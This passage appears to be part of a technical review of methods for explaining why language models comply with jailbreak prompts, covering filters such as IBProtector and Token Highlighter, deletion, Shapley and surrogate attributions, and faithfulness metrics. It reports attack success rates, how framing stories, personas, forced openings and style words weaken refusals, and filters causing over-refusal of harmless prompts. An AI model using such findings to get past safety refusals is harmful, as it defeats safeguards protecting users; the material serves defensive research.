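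The filter's success is also little evidence that its masks explain why a model complies, because a defence without a mask did almost as well on Vicuna. Semantic Smooth has a language model rewrite the prompt, and Liu and colleagues ran it with a single summary of each prompt. PAIR succeeded against it 20.0 per cent of the time, or on one more prompt out of 120 than against IBProtector, and GCG succeeded equally rarely against both. IBProtector was clearly better on Llama-2, where PAIR succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time against it and 40.8 per cent against Semantic Smooth, and GCG succeeded 0.8 and 10.0 per cent of the time.

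All of these test prompts came from the same two attacks as the training prompts. Liu and colleagues report lower success rates for some attacks and target models that were not used to train the extractor. The attacks in the table were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see that a prompt has failed and try another.

Liu and colleagues simulated such an attacker by running PAIR against the filter and the target model together, for up to 20 rounds on each of 50 requests. On Vicuna, IBProtector reduced the attack's success rate from 92 per cent without a filter to 52 per cent, and raised the average number of rounds from about 6 to about 16. On Llama-2, it reduced the success rate from 52 to 36 per cent and raised the average from about 14 rounds to 16. IBProtector did better than the three other filters in this test.

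In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-tested classifiers that had seemed to resist attack because they were trained with an information bottleneck. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated this robustness, probably because the bottleneck had kept the attacks from getting useful gradients. PAIR doesn't use gradients, so that problem can't explain IBProtector's results against it. But a test with PAIR also can't show how well the extractor would resist an attacker who used its gradients.

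### A test by another group

In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared IBProtector with their own filter and several others, using 300 test cases per attack from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. IBProtector again blocked many attacks. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the success rate of GCG from 44 to 1 per cent and that of PAIR from 26 to 3 per cent. Vicuna-7B was harder to protect, with GCG's success rate falling from 81.67 to 17.33 per cent and PAIR's from 67.33 to 31.67 per cent.

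The results for harmless prompts were much worse than in the original paper. With IBProtector, Llama-2 and Vicuna each refused about 33 per cent of 2,000 harmless prompts, up from less than 1 per cent without it. On harmless questions that sound risky, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 15.76 to 87.83 per cent and Vicuna's from 5.34 to 68.78 per cent.

Differences between the tests could account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues took their ordinary test questions from the dataset they also used for training. Chen and colleagues mixed that dataset with two others, and had GPT-4 judge the replies instead of searching them for phrases. They also say they included only defences trained without jailbreak examples. The published version of IBProtector was trained with such examples, so they may have tested a different version. They were also promoting a rival filter, which refused only 2 to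 3 per cent of the same harmless prompts on these two models.

Even so, the result should lower confidence in the masks as explanations. If masking makes a model refuse a third of harmless prompts, a refusal after masking is weak evidence that the mask found anything harmful. Stray full stops and missing words alone might make the model refuse.

There is little evidence on newer models. The newest model in Liu and colleagues' own tests was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues tested their own filter on Llama-3-8B, but IBProtector only on Llama-2 and Vicuna. Pratap and colleagues audited six other defences on newer open models, but none of those defences learns a mask.

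### Later filters

Later filters choose tokens by other criteria, which affects how their marks should be interpreted. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to keep the words that express a prompt's "true intention". They used language models to create the training examples, either by shortening a long prompt to its intention or by expanding a short one. A program then marked the words in the long version that matched the short one. GPT-4o refused more than 73 per cent of the malicious prompts it was asked to shorten, so Li and colleagues gave those to less restricted models. The final set contained about 221,000 examples.

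SecurityLingua leaves the user's prompt intact and copies the kept words into the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions, as a statement of what the user wants. In tests on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average attack success rate fell from 35 to 1 per cent, and GPT-4 refused none of the questions from four ordinary benchmarks. This is a strong result for the filter, but the target model still receives the discarded words, so the result can't show that those words caused it to comply.

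Li and colleagues write that choosing words from the prompt "guarantees the faithfulness of the intention extraction". They seem to mean that the extracted text can't contain invented words. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense would require the marks to reflect how the target model produced its output. The training labels record another language model's interpretation of the request and contain no information about that process.

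*GuardNet* (2025) runs an attack on a harmless prompt, compares the two versions, and labels every changed token as adversarial. An added token that had no effect gets the same label as one that was decisive, so the labels don't show "which parts of a prompt contribute to successful jailbreaks", as they are supposed to.

*SafePTR* (2025) removes tokens inside models that read both images and text, without any training. At certain early-middle layers, it compares each token with a safety instruction and removes those furthest from it in meaning. Later layers restore some of the harmless information. According to *SafePTR*, fewer than 1 per cent of tokens in those early-middle layers "are responsible for inducing unsafe behaviors". That is a much stronger causal claim than Liu and colleagues make. However, the filter chooses tokens by their distance from the instruction, and a token can be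 far from the instruction without having caused the behaviour.

SENTINEL, Chen and colleagues' filter, scores tokens while the target model is replying. It gives high scores to tokens in stretches of the prompt and the reply that are close in meaning, and it stops the reply if the model's internal state suggests that the high-scoring text is harmful. Unlike IBProtector's scores, these depend on the harmful answer the model actually writes, but similarity mostly shows what that answer is about. In the invented prompt, a harmful answer would resemble the request (R). The instruction about how to begin (O) might get a low score even if the model would have refused without it.

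Chen and colleagues check their scores by measuring how often a token from the original request outranks another token. Random scores would give 0.5, and theirs often gave close to 1. They then designed attacks to mislead the scoring, and on Vicuna the figure fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, which means the filter usually ranked the wrong tokens higher. Yet these attacks succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time, because the model's replies were often off-topic or gibberish.

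### Two claims to test

When a model refuses a prompt that IBProtector has masked, a tester could conclude that the kept tokens preserve the harmful request well enough for the model to recognise and refuse it. The tester could also conclude that the suppressed tokens had made the model comply. Liu and colleagues argue only for something like the first conclusion. Their conference slides list "faithfulness" under "Future Explorations", so they don't treat the accuracy of their explanations as settled.

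A single refusal can't test the two claims separately, because keeping some tokens and suppressing the rest are the same edit. In the invented prompt, a mask that keeps the request and suppresses the story and the opening instruction lowers the probability of harmful compliance from 0.90 to 0.02. Both claims are true in this case. A mask that makes the request unreadable scores slightly better, lowering the probability to 0, but the first claim is then false and the refusal provides no evidence for the second.

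To support the claim about kept tokens, the tester would have to show that the refusal depends on those tokens and not on the full stops around them. To test the claim about suppressed tokens, the tester could put them back while keeping the request readable, and see whether the model complies again.

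## Masks from gradients and from deleting tokens

Researchers can also compute a mask without training an extractor, by measuring how changes to a single prompt affect the target model. The methods that need the least computation use the model's gradients, which take one forward and one backward pass. Other methods delete parts of the prompt and run the model again, which takes more computation but is closer to the experiments on the invented prompt.

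### Token Highlighter

Token Highlighter scores each token by how sensitive the probability of its fixed agreeable sentence, *y*, is to the token's embedding. In the version that Hu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, the score for the embedding *x*ᵢ in a prompt *x* is

Influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(*y* | *x*)‖₂.

The gradient ∇ᵢ has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with that number. The bars denote the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The filter ranks all *n* tokens by this length, marks the top *αn*, and replaces each marked embedding *x*ᵢ with *βxᵢ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1.

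Hu and colleagues set *α* to 0.25, and *β* to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B. They shrink embeddings rather than delete tokens because earlier work found that deletion made models much worse at answering ordinary questions.

They tested the filter on 100 harmful requests, applying six attacks to each: GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, AIM and Many-shot. AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts by mutation and selection, AIM uses a hand-written persona, and Many-shot places 32 invented dialogues before the request. As a control, they shrank randomly chosen tokens.

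| Test on Vicuna-7B | No filter | Token Highlighter | Random tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 87% | 14% | 49% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 72% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 50% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 0% | 29% |
| AIM | 85% | 5% | 75% |
| Average of the six attacks | 73.0% | 14.2% | 55.0% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 77.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% |

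The win rate is the share of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. Among the rival filters that kept a high win rate, Gradient Cuff did best, with an average attack success rate of 40.8 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 24.3 per cent, but that doesn't match the six rates in its own table.)

The gap between Token Highlighter and the random control is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters on Vicuna. It hardly matters on Llama-2, where attacks succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time without a filter, 1.8 per cent with Token Highlighter and 3.0 per cent with random shrinking. Token Highlighter is weakest against PAIR and TAP, whose success rates on Vicuna stayed above half their unfiltered level. These attacks use persuasive prompts, which an auditor would most want explained.

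How far the filter shrinks the marked tokens matters as much as which tokens it marks. The filter marks the same tokens whatever the value of *β*, because it scores them before shrinking any. But when Hu and colleagues raised *β* from 0.3 to 0.4 on Vicuna, the average attack success rate rose from 14.2 to 46.3 per cent. For the AIM attack it rose from 5 to 85 per cent, the same rate as without the filter. An auditor would therefore conclude that the marked tokens were essential to AIM if they used 0.3, but that they made no difference if they used 0.4.

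### What a gradient norm can mean

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) classes Token Highlighter as "sensitivity analysis", which is accurate. The score is the fastest rate at which the log-probability could change under a small change to the token's embedding. It doesn't show whether the token currently makes agreement more or less likely.

Shrinking moves an embedding in one particular direction, towards zero. For small changes, the effect on the log-probability is about

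−(1 − *β*) *x*ᵢ · ∇ᵢ,

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Unlike a length, this product can be negative. Suppose two tokens both have gradients of length 5, but their products are 4 and −4. With *β* at 0.3, the formula predicts that shrinking the first token lowers the log-probability of the agreeable sentence by 2.8, while shrinking the other raises it by 2.8. Token Highlighter gives both the same score and shrinks both.

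Harmful prompts often contain words that make a model more likely to refuse. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of prompts that eight recent models had answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. A score that gives the size of a word's effect but not its direction could mark such a word as a cause of compliance, and weakening that word could help the attacker.

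A token can even have opposite effects at once. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) split the contributions of Llama-3-70B's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by the part of the prompt they came from. The jailbreak template strongly suppressed one group of heads (median about −4) and raised another (about +2). The harmful words had a median contribution near zero in both groups.

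A gradient also describes only tiny changes. Suppose two tokens' embeddings are scaled by *s*, and the first token contributes tanh(5*s*) to the log-probability while the second contributes 0.2*s*. At full strength, where *s* is 1, the first curve has flattened to a slope of about 0.001, while the second has a slope of 0.2, so the gradient ranks the second token far higher. But removing the first token would lower the log-probability by 1.0, five times as much as removing the second.

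Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-zero embedding, to the real input. In the example, it would give the two tokens scores of 1.0 and 0.2, and it also keeps the sign of each token's effect. But the scores depend on the baseline, and most points along the path are embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

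The fixed sentence is another source of error, because the model might not have written it. According to *SDialog* (2025), the most likely first token of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. Refusals are more uniform, but a fixed opening is still an imperfect measure of them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals began with "I can't", but the probability of that opening separated refused from answered prompts with a score of 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

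Hu and colleagues tried two other agreeable openings, and the average attack success rate on Vicuna stayed between 14.2 and 14.5 per cent, which suggests the filter works with different openings. They compared only attack success and win rates, so the filter may still have marked different tokens depending on the opening.

The unit of analysis can also change the ranking. In IBM's demonstration notebook, the gibberish came first when the tool scored the prompt word by word. When it scored the same prompt by phrases, a fragment that imitates an agreeable opening came first and the opening verb of the harmful request came second. The notebook also pools token gradients differently in the two runs, so the size of the unit may not be the only reason for the change.

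### Removing one part, or adding one

Leave-one-out measures removal directly. If *f*(*x*) is the outcome for the full prompt, the score of part *i* is

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

For the invented prompt, this gives 0.90 for the harmful request (R), 0.35 for the framing story (F) and 0.30 for the opening instruction (O). A prompt with *n* parts requires *n* + 1 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each removal.

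In practice this takes more computation, because estimating a rate of harmful compliance requires many replies. With 100 replies per prompt, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Scoring every token of a 100-token prompt this way would take 10,100 replies, and most single tokens would probably change the rate by less than the standard error.

Many researchers therefore measure the probability of a fixed reply, which takes one pass per prompt and no sampling. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation further, for example by scoring with a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less its scores matched the target model's. That is a serious drawback for an auditor, since a smaller model may refuse for different reasons.

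The margin of safety that Tang and colleagues use to repair prompts is

*M*(*x*) = log P(safe reply | *x*) − log P(unsafe reply | *x*),

with both terms averaged over tokens. The leave-one-out score of an instruction *s* is *M*(*x* without *s*) − *M*(*x*), so a positive score means that deleting the instruction makes the prompt safer. Their add-one-in score starts from a minimal prompt *x*₀ and measures *M*(*x*₀ with *s*) − *M*(*x*₀), so a positive score means that the instruction is protective. Both scores have a sign, which lets the researchers turn them into edits. They delete instructions whose removal raises the margin by more than 0.2, add candidate instructions that raise it by more than 0.15, and keep the new prompt if the total gain is at least 0.1.

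In their privacy example, a user asks for digits of a client's social security number. An instruction that conveyed urgency was the largest risk, and the edits raised the margin by 14.41. By the paper's formula, that multiplies the average odds per token by about 1.8 million, which seems too large for an average, so the printed figure may be a sum. The researchers hypothesize that a larger margin leads to safer replies.

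Add-one-in scores depend heavily on the minimal prompt they start from. If the minimal version of the invented prompt is R alone, the story adds 0.58 and the opening instruction adds 0.53. If the minimal version is empty, R adds 0.02 and the other parts add nothing.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid choosing a single starting point by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. The parts of the prompt are the members, and *v*(*S*) is the outcome when only the parts in *S* are present. The value of part *i* is

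*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts. This is the average amount that part *i* adds when someone builds up the prompt one part at a time, over every possible order.

The three parts of the invented prompt, the request (R), the story (F) and the opening instruction (O), can be added in six orders. In the order R, F, O, the request adds 0.02, the story 0.58 and the instruction 0.30. In the order F, O, R, the story and the instruction add nothing, and the request adds 0.90. Each part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six orders, which is about 0.50 for the request, 0.21 for the story and 0.19 for the instruction.

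The Shapley values add up to 0.90, the probability of harmful compliance for the full prompt, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.55. The story raises this probability only if the request is present, so leave-one-out counts the story's effect twice, once for removing the story and once for removing the request. Shapley values split this joint effect between the story and the request.

A developer who wants to know what would happen if a filter deleted the story needs the leave-one-out score, 0.35. The Shapley value, 0.21, is the story's share of the credit for the 0.90 if every order of assembly counts equally, and is not the result of any single deletion.

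An auditor needs the comparison in which every version keeps R. In that comparison, the Shapley values for the other two parts are 0.465 and 0.415, which add up to the full difference of 0.88. The scores for the story and the instruction more than double, although the model is the same.

Computing exact Shapley values requires all 2ⁿ combinations of n parts, which is 8 for three parts and more than a million for twenty sentences. SHAP, a widely used family of methods from 2017, estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

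### Fitted surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the model's response to deletions. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

*f̂*(*v*) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The researcher runs the model on random combinations, finds the weights that best fit the results, and reads the weights as attribution scores. LIME, published in 2016, popularised this approach.

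An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight combinations of the invented prompt gives weights close to the Shapley values, but it fits the data poorly because a weighted sum cannot represent how the other parts depend on R. It predicts a 22 per cent chance of harmful compliance for the story and instruction without the request, when the true figure is 0, and 74 per cent for the full prompt, when the true figure is 90.

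| Method | R | F | O | Prompts to run for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 | *n* + 1 |
| Add-one-in, from an empty prompt | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | *n* + 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 2ⁿ |
| Linear surrogate | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 | As many as the researcher chooses |

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used surrogates to find which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement. They measured the probability of the model's own reply, which avoids Token Highlighter's problem with a fixed sentence. They converted the probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which suits a weighted sum better because it has no upper or lower limit. They fitted the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero.

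This works with few runs if only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence document, where leave-one-out would have needed 99. In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, surrogates built from 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient norms at finding sentences whose removal made the reply less likely. This is evidence against using gradient norms to predict the effect of removing a sentence, although the tests covered question answering and summaries, not jailbreaks.

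Cohen-Wang and colleagues' closest experiment to jailbreaks is a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time. But an injected instruction is a single decisive sentence, which is the easy case for LASSO, and a jailbreak that spreads its persuasion over a whole conversation would be harder.

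Using the model's own reply can also overstate how much a persona contributes to a jailbreak. If the persona makes the model answer in character, deleting it will make that exact reply far less likely, even if the model would still give the same harmful help in plain words. The persona would then get a high score because of its effect on style.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one surrogate to predict the effects of deletions across many prompts, using the target model's attention weights as inputs. Scoring a new prompt then takes little compute. The surrogate learns from the observed effects of removing text, whereas IBProtector's extractor learns from the replies its designers wanted.

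### Deletions that explain a classifier

Erase-and-check, a filter that Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also deletes tokens, but it gives the shortened prompts to a safety classifier. It blocks the original prompt if the classifier labels that prompt or any shortened version harmful. If an attacker added a string to a harmful request, one of the deletions should remove exactly that string, so that the classifier checks the request alone.

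The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy and the range of deletions checked. A 40-token prompt has about 1.2 billion versions with up to ten tokens missing, so the filter can check only some of them. Hu and colleagues checked at most 50 per prompt and used the target model itself as the classifier. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 48 to 5 per cent, but AIM's fell only from 85 to 71 per cent. The win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 77.2 to 21.1 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to false alarms.

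Suppose the classifier passes the full invented prompt but flags it without the story. This shows that the story hid the request from the classifier, but the target model might have refused the full prompt anyway or complied with the shortened one. Even when one model does both jobs, as in Hu and colleagues' test, judging whether a prompt is harmful is a different task from replying to it.

Attributing a judge model's score to parts of the prompt raises the same problem. *JailNewsBench* (2026), a test of whether jailbreaks can make models write fake news, uses integrated gradients to attribute a judge's harmfulness score to the original instruction, the jailbreak instruction and the news article. It concludes that the jailbreak instruction mainly affects whether an attack succeeds and the original instruction mainly affects the quality of the fake news. But because the judge scores a reply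 that already exists, its gradients show which parts of the prompt influenced the score, not which parts led the target model to write the reply.

### Attribution on refusals and jailbreak prompts

Much recent work is on the causes of unnecessary refusals, which are safer to study than harmful answers. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) used gradients to find the three tokens that contributed most to each refusal of a harmless prompt. Words such as "Exploit" and "Fraud" came up often, and *EVOREFUSE* presents this as confirmation that such words trigger refusals. Gradients alone can't confirm that, for the same reasons that apply to Token Highlighter.

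*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared the words picked out by three methods with the words annotators had marked as likely triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B, SHAP matched the annotations 82 per cent of the time, integrated gradients 76 per cent and single-token deletion 71 per cent. These figures measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement. Only deletion directly tests what happens when a single word is removed, and it matched the annotations least often, so the annotators may have marked some words that the model didn't depend on.

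The researchers then had a language model rephrase the prompts to avoid the words that SHAP had flagged. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless prompts rose from 91.6 to 98.7 per cent. This is some evidence that the flagged words mattered, but rephrasing changes much else in a prompt, and the researchers did not test rephrasing that avoided randomly chosen words instead. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models also learn to refuse in response to the harmless wording that surrounds alarming words in training examples.

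*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses both gradients and deletion to study a jailbreak detector. The detector puts a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt and flags the prompt if the model is unsure of the first word of its reply. On Vicuna-7B, gradient scores gave the added sentence more influence for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, which the researchers offer as the reason the detector works. In a more direct test of the sentence's effect, removing it lowered the detector's score against AutoDAN from 0.80 to 0.17, far worse than guessing. The detector therefore depends on the sentence, but this test doesn't establish that the gradients explain why.

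Zhang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on single words, because they changed the words and sampled ten replies to each prompt. When they replaced one suspect word with a harmless synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models. Replacing a word they expected to have no effect, a control that the gradient-based studies lack, changed refusals by at most 2 points.

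They also tested words that people might expect to make a model comply. They appended 24 hand-picked words, including some that suggest fiction, education or professional authority, to prompts for Qwen3.5-4B. None of the six classes of words reliably lowered refusals. They then scanned 71,583 words and found that the most effective ones named a literary style or tone. Adding one of these to harmful prompts lowered refusals by about 19 percentage points compared with adding a neutral word of the same length. Checking whether a mask highlighted the expected words would therefore have been a poor way to judge it.

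## Scoring a mask by removing and keeping tokens

Researchers can also judge a mask by editing the prompt and running the model again. If the marked tokens caused an answer, removing them should change it, and keeping only those tokens might preserve it. Most studies measure these two effects with scores designed for classifiers, which give each input one of a few labels. These scores are harder to apply to jailbreak prompts, because the researcher has to decide what counts as the same answer and which parts of the prompt must stay.

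### The ERASER scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets for tasks such as sorting film reviews and checking claims against Wikipedia. In each one, people had marked words that support the right answer. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a model assigns to its original answer given the input *x*, and let *S* be the selected tokens. Then

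comprehensiveness(*S*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

sufficiency(*S*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*S* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the answer depended on the selected tokens. Low sufficiency, despite the name, means that the selected tokens were nearly enough to produce the answer on their own. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected tokens made the model more confident in its answer, even though those tokens were meant to explain it.

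On film reviews, the tokens that LIME ranked highest scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, averaged over masks of several sizes. Randomly ranked tokens scored 0.058 and 0.330. Attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME did but scored only 0.129 for comprehensiveness. They were therefore more plausible than LIME's rankings but less faithful by this measure. DeYoung and colleagues offered both scores as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

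A mask can score perfectly on one test and fail the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of an online comment containing two personal attacks, only one of which an annotator had marked. The marked attack alone was enough for the model to classify the comment as abusive, but removing it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001 because the other attack remained.

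Papers also differ in what they call these scores and in whether a high score is good. Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency drop from 1, so a high score is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "comprehensiveness" for how much of the answer remains after the removal, so a low score is good. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) prints the usual formulas but describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top tokens, which is comprehensiveness. It is safest to ignore the name and check which tokens the researchers removed.

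### The scores depend on the comparison

The invented prompt leads to harmful compliance 90 per cent of the time when the request (R), the story (F) and the opening instruction (O) are all present. The rate is 60 per cent with R and F, 55 per cent with R and O, 2 per cent with R alone, and 0 per cent without R. In the last two columns below, every edited prompt includes R.

| Selected parts | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, R always present | Sufficiency, R always present |
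|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| F and O | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| O | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| R and F | 0.90 | 0.30 | – | – |

One mask selects only the request, and another selects everything else. Both score close to the maximum for comprehensiveness and both fail on sufficiency, because harmful compliance requires a harmful request and, nearly always, some wrapping as well. Removing R is the same edit as keeping only F and O. The comprehensiveness of any selection equals the sufficiency of everything outside it, so two edited prompts are enough to compute all four scores for these two masks.

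Keeping R in every prompt changes the sufficiency of F and O from 0.90, the worst possible, to 0, the best possible, even though the model and the selected parts are the same. The auditor wants to know why the model complied instead of refusing, and the score tests this when R is kept. Without R, it tests whether the wrapping alone would produce harmful help, which it wouldn't. Readers can't interpret a reported sufficiency of 0.90 unless the paper says what stayed in the prompt.

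With R always present, the story's scores of 0.35 and 0.30 show that it matters, but that the opening instruction can partly replace it. Sun's cruder scoring would hide this because it counts only whether the model's decision flips. If the decision is whether the model complies more than half the time, the story and the instruction would each look sufficient but unnecessary.

Even with a fixed comparison, the two scores can rank masks in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small artificial model that has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing one pair of inputs lowers the output by 15, and keeping only that pair lowers it by 13. For a second pair, the drops are 19 and 14. Comprehensiveness favours the second pair because removing it lowers the output more, while sufficiency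 favours the first because keeping only that pair lowers the output less. Every number is exact, so estimation error does not cause the disagreement.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a mask can mean either that the output depends on the marked inputs or that those inputs are enough to produce it. Only the intended use can settle which meaning applies. For jailbreaks, a filter designer needs comprehensiveness to know what to suppress. A developer writing adversarial training examples would care more about sufficiency with R present, because they want to find wrapping that reliably breaks a refusal.

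### Averaged and normalised scores

Attribution methods rank tokens but don't say how many to select. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of tokens that people had marked in each dataset. Nobody has such an average for jailbreak prompts, and Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that a cut-off that varies between datasets makes the scores incomparable. The usual remedy is to remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the drops:

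(1/(*B* + 1)) Σₖ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*ₖ) ],

where *S*ₖ contains the tokens removed by step *k*, the sum runs from *k* = 0 (nothing removed) to *B*, and *B* is 5. The sufficiency version keeps the same growing shares of tokens.

Averaging can penalise a correct ranking if the cause is a long passage. Suppose the story takes up 40 tokens of a 100-token prompt and the ranking puts those tokens first. The early steps remove one, five and ten of them, and the model can probably still follow the story. Only the last step removes the whole story, and it also removes ten other tokens, which may be the request.

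The invented prompt has three parts, so removing them one at a time and averaging the three drops is simpler. Removing R first gives a drop of 0.90 at every step, so the average is also 0.90. Removing F, then O, then R gives drops of 0.35, 0.88 and 0.90, which average 0.71. That is only slightly above the lowest possible score of 0.69, which comes from removing O, then F, then R.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, correct for this by rescaling each average between the lowest and highest that any order could achieve:

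normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The order F, O, R then scores 0.08 out of 1. If R stays in every prompt, only two orders are possible. Starting with the story averages 0.615 and starting with the instruction averages 0.59, which normalising turns into 1 and 0. A difference of 0.025 then looks like the difference between a perfect ranking and a useless one, so reports should give the raw limits with any normalised score.

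The range of possible scores depends on the model as well as the prompt. Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. They also built two simple models that add up weighted inputs, for which the correct attributions are known exactly. The correct ranking scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on one model and 0.90 on the other, only because the second relies on fewer inputs. No ranking could score above 0.60 in a model where either of two inputs was enough, while the best ranking reached 0.925 in a model that needed both. The maximum score would be similarly low for jailbreak prompts with redundant parts, such as a story and an opening instruction that each work alone.

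Comparisons between chatbots need this correction. In the original IBProtector tests, GCG succeeded on 82.5 per cent of prompts against undefended Vicuna and 27.5 per cent against Llama-2. A mask can't lower the success rate below zero, so an average comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be poor on Vicuna and almost perfect on Llama-2.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and ten parts can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Edin and colleagues therefore also provide an approximate search that extends only the most promising orders at each step.

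Carton and colleagues use a correction that takes less compute, since it needs only one extra run. They divide each score by the "null difference", which is the model's confidence in its answer on the full input minus its confidence on an empty one. For an auditor, the right equivalent of an empty input is R alone, which makes the null difference 0.88 for the invented prompt. Removing the story then eliminates 40 per cent of the wrapping's effect (0.35 / 0.88), while adding the story to the plain request produces 66 per cent of it (0.58 / 0.88).

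### Soft scores

Ordinary scores treat every selected token alike, so two methods that select the same ten tokens get the same score, even if one rates a single token highly and the other rates all ten equally. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of each token instead. They scale the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly set numbers in each token's embedding to zero. For a token with score *a*ᵢ, soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − *a*ᵢ, so important tokens lose the most, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability *a*ᵢ.

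The method would suit IBProtector's keep-probabilities, which already lie between 0 and 1. It would also avoid counting a token with a keep-probability of 0.51 as fully in the mask.

Zhao and Aletras tested whether the soft scores are better by checking how often each score rated a real attribution method above random numbers. On four classification tasks, ordinary comprehensiveness did so 39.4 per cent of the time and the soft version 52.9 per cent. The figures for sufficiency were 34.9 and 46.2 per cent. The improvement is consistent, but the results are still close to chance. Ties may partly explain the low rates, because the scores set negative drops to zero and a tie doesn't count as a win.

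Soft and ordinary scores both depend on how a model reacts to damaged text, and that reaction may be arbitrary. Zaman and Belinkov avoid damaged text by giving a multilingual model the same sentence in two languages and checking whether an attribution method highlights matching words. However, a method that always highlighted nouns would do well on this test regardless of which words the model relied on. The test can therefore detect an inconsistent mask, but it can't confirm that a mask shows what caused the model's output.

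### From labels to generated replies

A chatbot can comply with a harmful request in many wordings, whereas a film review has only two possible labels, so the researcher has to choose what *f* measures before computing either score.

One option is to measure the probability of the model's original reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate ContextCite this way, removing the top-ranked sources and recording how far the log-probability of the original reply falls. This is the same measure as comprehensiveness. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) also uses it to evaluate a method that chooses which deletions to try next based on the results so far. On one dataset, removing that method's three top-ranked segments lowered the average log-probability by 0.917, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite's top three and 0.107 for three random segments.

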